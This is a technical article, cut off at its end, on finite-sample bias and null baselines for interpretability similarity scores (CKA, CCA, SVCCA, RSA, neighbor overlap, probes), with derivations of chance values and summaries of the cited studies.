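# Finite-sample bias and missing null baselines in interpretability similarity claims

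## What similarity, probe and overlap scores measure, and what they are compared with

Interpretability research looks inside trained neural networks to find out what they have learned and how they produce their outputs. Many of its findings are single numbers. For example, researchers might report that the middle layers of two networks have a similarity of 0.6, that a simple classifier recovers a verb's tense from a network's activity with 83 percent accuracy, or that two methods pick out sets of components that overlap by a third.

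These scores can be high even when the claimed relationship is absent. On a small set of inputs, several common similarity scores are high for representations that share nothing, and a classifier can do well on randomly assigned labels. A score's null baseline is the value, or range of values, it takes when the claimed relationship is absent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline", which is accurate for some scores and some sample sizes.

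### The representation matrix

A network processes an input in stages called layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers called its activations. A representation matrix X holds one layer's activations for n inputs, with one row per input and d columns, where d is the layer's width. To compare two representations X and Y, researchers use the same inputs for both, so that row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same input. The two widths may differ.

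The tables in these comparisons often have many more columns (d) than rows (n), the reverse of what is usual in statistics. A standard image network, ResNet-18, produces about 200,000 numbers per image in its early layers, while brain recordings are expensive, so the number of images stays small. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared image networks with brain scans on 720 images. Samples can also be small in comparisons that don't use brain data. Gröger and colleagues, following an earlier protocol, compared language and image models on 1,024 image–text pairs, with d/n ranging from 0.19 to 8. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that some layers have more neurons than the network had training examples, so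 even using the whole training set would leave n below d.

### Scores that compare two representations

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty measures for comparing representations. The discussion below covers five of them (linear CKA, CCA, SVCCA, RSA and neighbor overlap), along with probe accuracy and the Jaccard index of two sets. For CKA, CCA and SVCCA, each column of X and Y has had its mean subtracted.

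Two representations can have different widths, and nothing says that column 7 of one should correspond to column 7 of the other. One way around this is to compare inputs with inputs inside each representation, and only then compare the results. The Gram matrix does the first half. It is the n by n table of inner products between every pair of rows:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad K_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j \rangle .$$

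A large positive entry means that the layer places inputs i and j in a similar direction. Write L for the Gram matrix of Y. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds everything up, and divides by the size of each table:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

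The subscript F marks the ordinary inner product and length of a matrix read as one long list of numbers, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either representation or multiplying it by a constant does not change CKA. Statisticians have called the same quantity the RV coefficient since the 1970s.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the columns instead. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then for a further pair uncorrelated with the one already found, and so on. The score is usually the mean of these correlations:

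$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb), \qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i ,$$

where r is the number of pairs. CCA is more forgiving than CKA: any invertible linear change to either representation, including a drastic stretch of some directions, leaves the score as it was. A direction that carries almost none of a layer's variance therefore counts as much as the dominant one. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) tries to limit the damage by discarding the weak directions beforehand. It replaces X and Y by their leading principal components, $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and computes

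$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{CCA}(\tilde X, \tilde Y).$$

Researchers choose how many components to keep when computing SVCCA. Klabunde and colleagues describe the usual choice as keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, while *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten. SVCCA scores from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

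Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Like CKA it compares pairs of inputs, but it records how far apart they are. Each representation yields a table D of distances, and the score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(D^X_{ij}),\ \mathrm{rank}(D^Y_{ij})\big), \quad i<j .$$

With 1,024 inputs the lists have 523,776 entries each, which looks like an enormous sample. It isn't, since every entry comes from the same 1,024 inputs. RSA and CKA are close relatives, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* notes that a version of RSA with an extra centering step is equivalent to CKA. Researchers also apply these scores beyond raw activations. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses SVCCA and RSA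 on the features that sparse autoencoders extract. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.)

Neighbor overlap, or mKNN for "mutual k-nearest neighbors", throws away even more of the geometry. For each input i it takes the k inputs nearest to it in X and the k nearest in Y, and counts how many appear in both:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

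Gröger and colleagues use k = 10, so a score of 0.3 means that, on average, an input keeps three of its ten neighbors. Distances affect the score only through how they rank the neighbors.

### Probes and overlapping sets

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property z, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. The network itself stays frozen. If g is the probe and $x_i$ the activations for the i-th of m test inputs, then

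$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i) = z_i\,],$$

the share of test inputs on which the probe is right. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses, this number depends on the probe and on the probing data as well as on the network.

The last score compares sets. Two methods may each select a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components said to carry out some behavior, or two training runs may each produce a list of features. The Jaccard index divides what the two sets share by what they cover together:

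$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For partly overlapping lists of equal length, the Jaccard index is lower than the fraction of neighbors they share, which is what mKNN measures. Two lists of ten neighbors with five in common score 0.5 on mKNN and 5/15, or 0.33, on the Jaccard index.

### A wrong average and a scattered one

Small samples cause two kinds of error in a score, and an ordinary correlation can illustrate both. The first is sampling variance. Suppose we measure two unrelated quantities, such as height and the last digit of a phone number, in five people. The correlation r will rarely be zero. Over many groups of five, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, here 0.5. This makes any single result unreliable, but the positive and negative errors cancel, so the mean of r over a thousand groups is close to zero.

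If each correlation is squared before averaging, positive and negative values no longer cancel. For unrelated quantities, the average of $r^2$ is $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of people in each group. With five people per group, that is 0.25, however many groups are averaged. This is finite-sample bias, and adding groups only narrows the error bar around the wrong value. Getting closer to zero requires either more people in each group (101 bring the average down to 0.01) or a formula that removes the excess.

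CKA is a squared score. For two representations of width one, the formula above reduces to exactly $r^2$. Wider representations add many squared terms, none of which can be negative, and Gröger and colleagues show that the chance value grows with the ratio d/n. CCA has a further problem because it searches for the best-correlated directions and always finds some, even in noise.

Suppose a paper reports a CKA of 0.6 between a language model and an image model. If unrelated representations with the same n and d score 0.02 on average, the reported score is 59 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement (0.58 out of 0.98). If they average 0.58, it is only about 5 percent of the way (0.02 out of 0.42). That small excess would be real if unrelated scores all fell within 0.002 of 0.58, but chance could explain it if they ranged over 0.05 on either side. Accounting for chance can also reverse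 rankings. A narrower network that scores 0.5 with a chance value of 0.02 shows far more agreement than one that scores 0.6 with a chance value of 0.58.

### Four kinds of null baseline

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" The answer depends on what the chance baseline is supposed to rule out, and researchers can construct that baseline in at least four ways.

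Researchers usually compare a similarity score with a permutation null. They hold X fixed, shuffle the rows of Y so that the activations for one input are paired with those for another, and recompute the score, repeating this many times. Shuffling removes the correspondence between the two representations but preserves each one's width and internal structure, so the comparison shows whether the score depends on the two systems responding alike to the same inputs. A control that fills a matrix with random numbers destroys the internal structure as well. Murphy and colleagues run both controls on brain recordings and argue that ordinary CKA partly reflects the general structure of such recordings, whichever image the person was looking at.

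For a probe, the baseline comes from randomizing the labels. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels from the same activations, its success on the real ones is stronger evidence about the probe than about the network. When the labels are shuffled completely, nothing the probe learns from the training data carries over to the test data, so its accuracy on held-out inputs falls to chance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set a harder test. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. They call this a control task, and they define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and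 71.2 percent on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Their selectivity was therefore 26.0 and 4.5 percentage points.

The method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines selectivity in the same way, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a new shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state will lead to success, but a probe could score well using only the state's position in the sequence. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this second control.

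Neither shuffle shows whether training contributed to the result. To test that, researchers repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network still preserves information about its input, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extract a good deal from random features. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe for positive or negative sentiment reached non-trivial accuracy when trained on 300 film-review sentences passed through a randomly initialized BERT (a 2018 language model). The labels were real, and the probe picked up a real signal that came from the words rather than from any training of BERT. The paper describes the hardest cases as those where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. It also lists finer variants of this control, such as resetting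 only one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint, each of which isolates a different contribution.

The overlap between two sets should be compared with the overlap between random sets of the same sizes drawn from the same pool. This shows whether two methods agree more than they would by chance. Chance overlap depends heavily on set size. For example, two halves of the same list of components, each drawn independently at random, have a Jaccard index of about a third.

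### Above chance is not yet in use

A score can exceed the right baseline and still not support the claim based on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate error from noisy estimation. It occurs when a researcher measures one quantity but makes a claim about another, for example by taking a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

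Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this step in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For some networks they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs in which tense could not help with the task. Other networks trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense. For one of the network designs, probes then predicted tense with 82.8 percent accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after mixed training, where guessing gives 50. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors, since probe accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent when the same design started from random word vectors. A label shuffle would have confirmed that the activations encoded tense, even though using tense could not have helped the network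 with its training task.

Conversely, similarity scores can stay high while a representation loses useful information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, smallest first, and compared what remained with the original. They counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the CKA distance between two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which happened only after they had deleted 97 percent of the components. By then a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 percent to 63 percent, losing more than half of its margin over guessing.

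## Why unrelated representations get a high CKA score

Unrelated representations often have a CKA score noticeably above zero. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices. For two long lists of random numbers, this cosine is usually close to zero, but the diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each input's inner product with itself, which is never negative. Any two Gram matrices therefore resemble each other a little, even when the networks have nothing in common. The size of this effect depends on the number of inputs and on how many directions each representation uses, and statisticians have had an exact formula for it since 1995.

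### From the cross-covariance to a positive score

Dividing the numerator and the denominator of linear CKA by $(n-1)^2$ leaves the score unchanged and turns the numerator into the squared size of the cross-covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y .$$

The entry $C_{ab}$ is the covariance, over the n inputs, between column a of X and column b of Y. Gröger and colleagues calculate its expected size in the simplest case, where X and Y are independent, the rows are independent draws, and every column has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with the other columns of its table.

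Take a single entry and write x and y for the activations before centering:

$$C_{ab} = \frac{1}{n-1}\Big(\sum_i x_{ia}y_{ib} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{ia}\sum_j y_{jb}\Big).$$

Squaring the bracket produces three terms. The square of the first sum has expected value n, because each of the n products has an expected square of one and the cross terms average to zero. The square of the second part contributes $n\cdot n/n^2 = 1$. The mixed term contributes $-2$. Together they make $n-1$, and dividing by $(n-1)^2$ leaves $1/(n-1)$, the same value as the average squared correlation between two unrelated quantities. C has $d_1 d_2$ entries, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two widths, so

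$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_1 d_2}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, a typical entry is about 0.03 in size. But two layers of width 1,024 give more than a million entries, and their squares add up to about 1,025.

Whether 1,025 is a lot depends on the denominator of CKA, which contains the size of each representation's own covariance matrix. For X the true covariance matrix is the identity, with a squared size of $d_1$. The matrix estimated from n inputs is larger. It has $d_1$ diagonal entries close to one, plus $d_1(d_1-1)$ off-diagonal entries that ought to be zero and instead have an expected square of $1/(n-1)$ each. For normally distributed activations the total is $d_1(n+d_1)/(n-1)$. Dividing the expected numerator by the corresponding denominator gives

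$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_1}{n+d_1}\cdot\frac{d_2}{n+d_2}},$$

which is $d/(n+d)$ when both widths equal d. At n = 1,024, two independent noise representations of width 1,024 score about 0.50, and two of width 8,192 score about 0.89.

The Gram matrices give the same result and make the reason easier to see. For isotropic noise, which has equal variance in every direction, each diagonal entry of K is about d, while the off-diagonal entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt d$. The diagonal therefore contributes about $nd^2$ to the squared size of K, and the off-diagonal entries contribute about $n^2d$. When we multiply K by an unrelated L entry by entry and sum the products, the off-diagonal terms cancel on average and the diagonal terms add up to about $nd^2$. The score is therefore the diagonal's share of K's squared size, $nd^2/(nd^2+n^2d)$,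 which again simplifies to $d/(n+d)$.

As d grows, that share approaches one. The input vectors become about equally long and nearly perpendicular to one another, and any two representations with these properties have almost the same Gram matrix. The high score correctly reflects that both representations place all inputs about equally far apart, but it gives no information about which inputs either network treats as similar.

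### The same problem in gene-expression data

Biologists ran into this a decade before CKA reached neural networks. Gene-expression tables have few samples and thousands of genes, and the RV coefficient, which is linear CKA under its older name, came out high for almost every pair of tables. Smilde, Kiers and colleagues (2009), in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data*, traced the problem to the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Their approximation for two independent tables of standard normal numbers, as Murphy and colleagues quote it, is

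$$\mathrm{RV} \approx \frac{d_1d_2}{\sqrt{\big(d_1^2+(n+1)d_1\big)\big(d_2^2+(n+1)d_2\big)}} .$$

This simplifies to the expression derived above, with n + 1 in place of n because there is no centering step. The genomics paper *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* states the approximation for tables with many more columns than rows, but the calculation doesn't need that restriction.

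A high score for unrelated representations also leaves little room for related ones to score higher. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes a simulation by Smilde and colleagues that started with two uncorrelated tables and slowly raised the correlation between them. The RV coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99.

Murphy and colleagues ran a similar check at sizes typical of neural networks. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The approximation gives ordinary CKA scores of about 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000.

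Murphy and colleagues also write that independent random data can drive ordinary CKA to its maximum, but the score approaches one only if both matrices become far wider than the number of inputs. In this design, the reference matrix keeps its 1,024 columns, which caps the expected score at about 0.71 however wide the other matrix becomes.

Width inflates the scores of related representations too. Gröger and colleagues consider two noisy copies of a shared signal, built so that matching columns correlate at ρ. With unlimited inputs their CKA would be $\rho^2$. At any fixed n, Gröger and colleagues prove, it tends to one as the width grows, whatever the value of ρ. Dividing expectations as before fills in the values between:

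$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{n\rho^2 + d}{n+d}.$$

This is a weighted average of the true value and one, so a raw score can be far too high even when the similarity is real. If ρ is 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25, but the raw score with 1,024 inputs at width 1,024 is about 0.625.

### The exact average depends on effective dimension

In real activations, unlike isotropic noise, a few directions usually carry much of the variance. The formula in $d_1$ and $d_2$ then overstates the chance score, sometimes by a lot. A better formula gives the average score over every possible shuffle of one representation's inputs (the permutation null), and it needs no assumption about the distribution of the activations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof.

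Let K and L be the two centered Gram matrices. Hold K fixed and shuffle the inputs of L. Each diagonal entry of L is equally likely to land in each diagonal position, so the average there is $\mathrm{tr}(L)/n$, where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. Centering makes every row of L sum to zero. The $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries must therefore sum to $-\mathrm{tr}(L)$, and their average is $-\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n(n-1))$. The entries of K obey the same rule, with a diagonal that sums to $\mathrm{tr}(K)$ and off-diagonal entries that sum to $-\mathrm{tr}(K)$. Multiplying entry by entry gives

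$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle K, L_{\text{shuffled}}\rangle_F = \frac{\mathrm{tr}K\,\mathrm{tr}L}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}K\,\mathrm{tr}L}{n(n-1)} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}K\,\mathrm{tr}L}{n-1}.$$

Shuffling moves the entries of L around without changing its size, so the denominator of CKA stays constant and the division is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{\nu_X\,\nu_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \nu_X = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}K)^2}{\|K\|_F^2} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

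The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of K, which are proportional to the variance of the representation along each of its principal directions. The participation ratio ν, or effective dimension, roughly counts the directions with substantial variance. If m directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, ν equals m. A layer in which one direction carries half the variance can't have an effective dimension above 4, even if it is thousands of units wide. ν also can't exceed the layer's width or n − 1.

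The result is much older than CKA. Shi and colleagues call it classical, and Josse and Holmes trace it to a 1995 paper by Kazi-Aoual and colleagues. *Testing the significance of the RV coefficient* (Josse, Pagès and Husson, 2008) compares ways of using such formulas to approximate the whole distribution of shuffled scores without shuffling.

Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, reached the same average by another route, rotating one representation at random relative to the other instead of shuffling its inputs. He also derived how much the score varies around that average:

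$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2\,(n-1-\nu_X)(n-1-\nu_Y)}{(n-2)(n-1)^2(n+1)}.$$

Chance scores vary very little around their average. With 1,024 inputs, they average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0014 when both representations have an effective dimension of 20. When both have an effective dimension of 512, the scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Almost all of the error is bias, so repeating the second comparison on fresh pairs of unrelated representations would give about 0.50 every time.

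### Why nominal width can mislead

Gröger and colleagues summarize the bias as growing like d/n and call it the width confounder. This rule follows from the calculation above if each covariance matrix has a size of about $\sqrt d$, which is true when there are many more inputs than dimensions. When d is comparable to n, the estimation error in the denominator matters, and the rule overestimates the bias. The table compares the rule with the calculation for isotropic noise at n = 1,024. Its widths cover roughly the same range of d/n as their experiments.

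| Width d | d/n | Expected chance CKA | Effective dimension in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 162 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 512 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.89 | 909 |

At the largest width, the d/n rule gives a score of 8, but CKA can't exceed 1. Gröger and colleagues offer d/n only as the leading term, and the permutation method they recommend doesn't rely on it. But a reader who uses d/n to judge a published score will misjudge it when the bias is worst.

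The last column shows how the two formulas fit together. Noise of width 1,024 has an effective dimension of only 512 when we measure it on 1,024 inputs, because sampling error makes some directions look stronger than others. Dividing 512 by 1,023 gives the 0.50 in the table.

d/n fails in a second way when representations aren't isotropic, because width is then a poor guide to ν. Two representations that each have an effective dimension of 20 have a chance CKA of 20/1,023, about 0.02, whether they are 50 or 8,000 units wide. The formula uses the geometric mean of the two effective dimensions, so the chance score rises less when one representation is noisy than when both are. A representation of effective dimension 20 compared with one of 512 has a chance score of about 0.10.

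Shi and colleagues measured effective dimensions in four families of language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs and comparing each language model with 17 image models. The formula's predictions differed from the average of 500 shuffles by a median of less than 0.1 percent in every family. In the Pythia family, width grows eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, from 512 to 4,096, but the highest effective dimension of any layer grows less than twofold, from 92 to 167. The effective dimension of isotropic noise of the same widths would have grown from about 341 to 818.

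The chance score also differs between layers of equal width. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1, Shi and colleagues found an average chance score of 0.050 between the middle layer and the middle layers of the image models. For the layer pairs with the highest chance scores, which lie late in the language model, it was 0.185. All of the model's layers are equally wide, so no rule based on width, including d/n, could have predicted the difference. The raw score at mid depth was 0.184, and chance accounts for about a quarter of it. The same raw score in those late layers would be no higher than chance.

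Model size still matters, because effective dimension tends to rise with size within these families, and the chance score rises with it. For example, effective dimension rises from 202 in the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to 261 in the 13-billion-parameter one. But effective dimension also depends on how the activations are preprocessed. For the OpenLLaMA figures, Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling every input to the same length. Without the clipping, the 13-billion-parameter model's highest effective dimension was 178, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model's 180. Two papers that preprocess the same activations differently can therefore have different chance scores, and a correction that uses only n and d would not account for the difference.

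### Chance neighbor overlap

Neighbor overlap has a much simpler baseline. Pick an input i. In X it has k nearest neighbors among the other n − 1 inputs. After we shuffle the inputs of Y, its neighbors there are a random set of k of the same n − 1 inputs, and each of them has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbor in X. The expected number of shared neighbors is $k^2/(n-1)$. Dividing by k gives

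$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. At that level, about nine in ten inputs have no nearest neighbors in common between the two representations.

Width doesn't appear in the formula because each input has exactly k neighbors whether the representation has 10 dimensions or 10,000, and shuffling makes every set of k neighbors equally likely. Gröger and colleagues prove the result for independent random representations, and Shi and colleagues prove it for shuffles of any two given representations.

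This is an advantage over CKA, since researchers choose k and n and can keep both the same for every model they compare, but the baseline still matters. Shi and colleagues compared image and language models on captioned photographs. With k = 100 and 256 images, chance overlap is 100/255, or 0.39, and the median score was only 1.10 times that. With k = 10 and 16,384 images, the median score was 0.0085, about 14 times the chance value of 0.0006.

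### What the formulas assume

The cross-covariance result and the $d/(n+d)$ approximation assume independent inputs and uncorrelated columns of equal variance, and the approximation also assumes normally distributed activations. These results show where the bias comes from, but they are poor guides to its size in a trained network. To estimate that size, researchers can compute the two effective dimensions from the traces of the centered Gram matrices and their Frobenius norms, which CKA already requires. The same formula applies when CKA uses a nonlinear similarity measure instead of the inner product.

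The permutation averages are exact for any two tables, provided that ties between equally distant neighbors are rare or broken at random. Using them as a baseline assumes that a full shuffle shows how unrelated representations would score. Gröger and colleagues call this condition exchangeability, meaning that if the two representations had no relationship, the true pairing of inputs would look like any other. Grouped inputs, such as many frames from each of a few videos, violate it because a full shuffle breaks up the groups along with the pairing. For such inputs, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups or moving whole groups together, but the simple formulas then no longer apply. The formulas also cover only a single pair of layers chosen in advance, and taking the highest score over many pairs changes the baseline.

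The formulas also treat the columns as the complete representation. That is reasonable for an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit of a layer, but a brain recording captures only some of the neurons in an area. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) separates the effects of sampling too few inputs from those of sampling too few neurons. The chance score of random matrices comes from having too few inputs and disappears as more are added. Recording too few neurons also distorts CKA, and debiased CKA doesn't remove this distortion because it corrects only for the sampling of inputs.

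## Why CCA and SVCCA find correlated directions in noise

CCA gives unrelated representations a score above zero because it searches for the directions that correlate best. This chance score depends on how many directions each representation has, however little variance those directions explain. Of the two variants designed for neural networks, SVCCA searches fewer directions and projection-weighted CCA reweights the correlations, but neither reduces the chance score to zero.

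### How the search fits noise

A direction in a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's columns, and it assigns one number to each of the n inputs. After centering, these n numbers sum to zero, so they form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The vectors that a layer of width $d_1$ can produce fill a $d_1$-dimensional subspace. The correlation between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so each step of the CCA search finds the smallest angle still available between the two layers' subspaces.

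With four inputs, each neuron's centered activations form a vector in a three-dimensional space. Two layers of width two then span two planes through the origin, and two such planes always share a line. A vector along that line belongs to both layers, so the first canonical correlation is exactly 1, even if the activations are random numbers. In general, layers of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ share at least $d_1+d_2-(n-1)$ dimensions on $n$ inputs whenever that number is positive, and every shared dimension produces a correlation of exactly 1. Two unrelated layers of width 600 therefore have at least 201 perfect correlations on 1,000 inputs.

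Narrower layers need not share any direction, but their subspaces still come closer together than chance correlations between single columns would suggest. To calculate how close, let $P_X = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ be the matrix that projects onto the subspace of X, and define $P_Y$ in the same way. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show that the squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of $P_XP_Y$. Their sum is therefore the trace:

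$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \mathrm{tr}(P_XP_Y) = \langle P_X, P_Y\rangle_F .$$

This is the numerator of CKA with projection matrices in place of Gram matrices, so its average over all shuffles of the inputs follows from the same argument. The trace of a projection matrix equals the dimension of its subspace. If neither layer has redundant columns,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i\rho_i^2 = \frac{d_1d_2}{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\overline{\rho^2} = \frac{\max(d_1,d_2)}{n-1},$$

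where the second formula divides the sum by the number of correlations, $\min(d_1,d_2)$. Two unrelated layers of width 100 on 1,000 inputs have an average squared correlation of 100/999, or 0.10.

The chance value of the average squared canonical correlation depends on a layer's full width, unlike that of CKA. This is because a projection matrix weights all directions in its subspace equally, so its effective dimension is the full width of the layer. In the smallest Pythia model, layers are 512 units wide but have effective dimensions of at most 92. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers like these would have a CKA of at most 0.09 and an average squared canonical correlation of 0.50.

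### How large the best correlation gets

The first correlation is much higher than the average. For normally distributed activations, Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the exact joint distribution of the squared correlations $x_1,\dots,x_{d_1}$ between unrelated representations, a result from 1939. If $d_1\le d_2$ and $d_1+d_2\le n-1$, their density is proportional to

$$\prod_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|\ \prod_i x_i^{(d_2-d_1-1)/2}(1-x_i)^{(n-2-d_1-d_2)/2}.$$

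The first product is zero whenever two correlations are equal, so near-ties are unlikely and the correlations spread out. The formula contains no covariance matrix, so the chance distribution is the same whether a layer spreads its variance evenly or concentrates it in a few directions.

In 1980 the statistician Kenneth Wachter worked out the limits of this spread for large samples and widths. With $a=d_1/(n-1)$, $b=d_2/(n-1)$ and $a+b<1$, the largest correlation between unrelated representations approaches

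$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{b(1-a)} .$$

For 1,000 inputs and two layers of width 100, a and b are both about 0.1, and the formula gives $2\sqrt{0.09}=0.6$. So the most correlated pair of directions has a correlation of about 0.6 in pure noise, although the average squared correlation is only 0.1. In a sample of this size, the largest correlation usually falls slightly below the limit of 0.6 and varies by only about 0.01 between random draws.

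The result doesn't require normally distributed activations. Yang (2020, *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*) proved that the largest correlation follows the same limiting distribution for a wide range of random entries, provided extreme values are rare enough.

The table gives the values for unrelated layers of equal width on 1,000 inputs. The last two columns are large-sample approximations for widths up to 250.

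| Width of each layer | Average ρ² | Average ρ | Largest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 750 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 (for 501 of the 750 pairs) |

Klabunde and colleagues list both averages as standard summaries for neural networks, but at width 100 the same noise scores 0.10 on one and 0.27 on the other.

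### When a layer is as wide as the sample

When both layers have at least n − 1 independent directions, each layer's subspace fills the whole space, so every CCA correlation equals 1 regardless of what the layers represent. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every similarity measure invariant to invertible linear transformations has this problem.

Suppose X and Y both have n rows and p columns, with p at least n, and their rows are linearly independent. We can add p − n further rows to each table to make two invertible square matrices, X′ and Y′. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible too, and $XA = Y$. So an invertible linear change turns X into Y. A measure s that ignores such changes must satisfy

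$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

for any third representation Z. It gives a trained layer and a table of random numbers the same score. More inputs can lift this restriction, but a better formula can't, unless it gives up the invariance.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. It was 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, 10.6 percent with the average squared canonical correlation, and 1.4 percent with the average canonical correlation. Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11 percent of the time.

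Layer width may explain part of this failure. The first layers of these networks produce 16,384 numbers per image, and the last convolutional layer produces 2,304. On the 50,000 training images, the average ρ² expected by chance is about 0.05 between a late layer and its true counterpart but 0.33 between a late layer and an unrelated early layer, so chance correlation strongly favors the wrong match. A second experiment in the same paper is consistent with this explanation. It used Transformer encoders, whose layers are all equally wide, with 75,804 tokens as inputs, and the average canonical correlation identified the right one of 12 sublayers 85 to 95 percent of the time.

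Gröger and colleagues measured average CCA on independent noise and found that it peaks when the width d is close to the number of inputs n, then falls in proportion to n/d. The fall is what we would expect from dividing by d, so it isn't an improvement. At most n − 1 correlations can be above zero, so with 1,024 inputs and a width of 2,048, dividing their sum by the width gives 0.50. Dividing by the number of nonzero correlations would give 1, but neither value contains any information about the two representations.

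### SVCCA and the number of directions it keeps

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued in *SVCCA* for removing a layer's lowest-variance directions before running CCA because many of them are mostly noise. They kept enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance.

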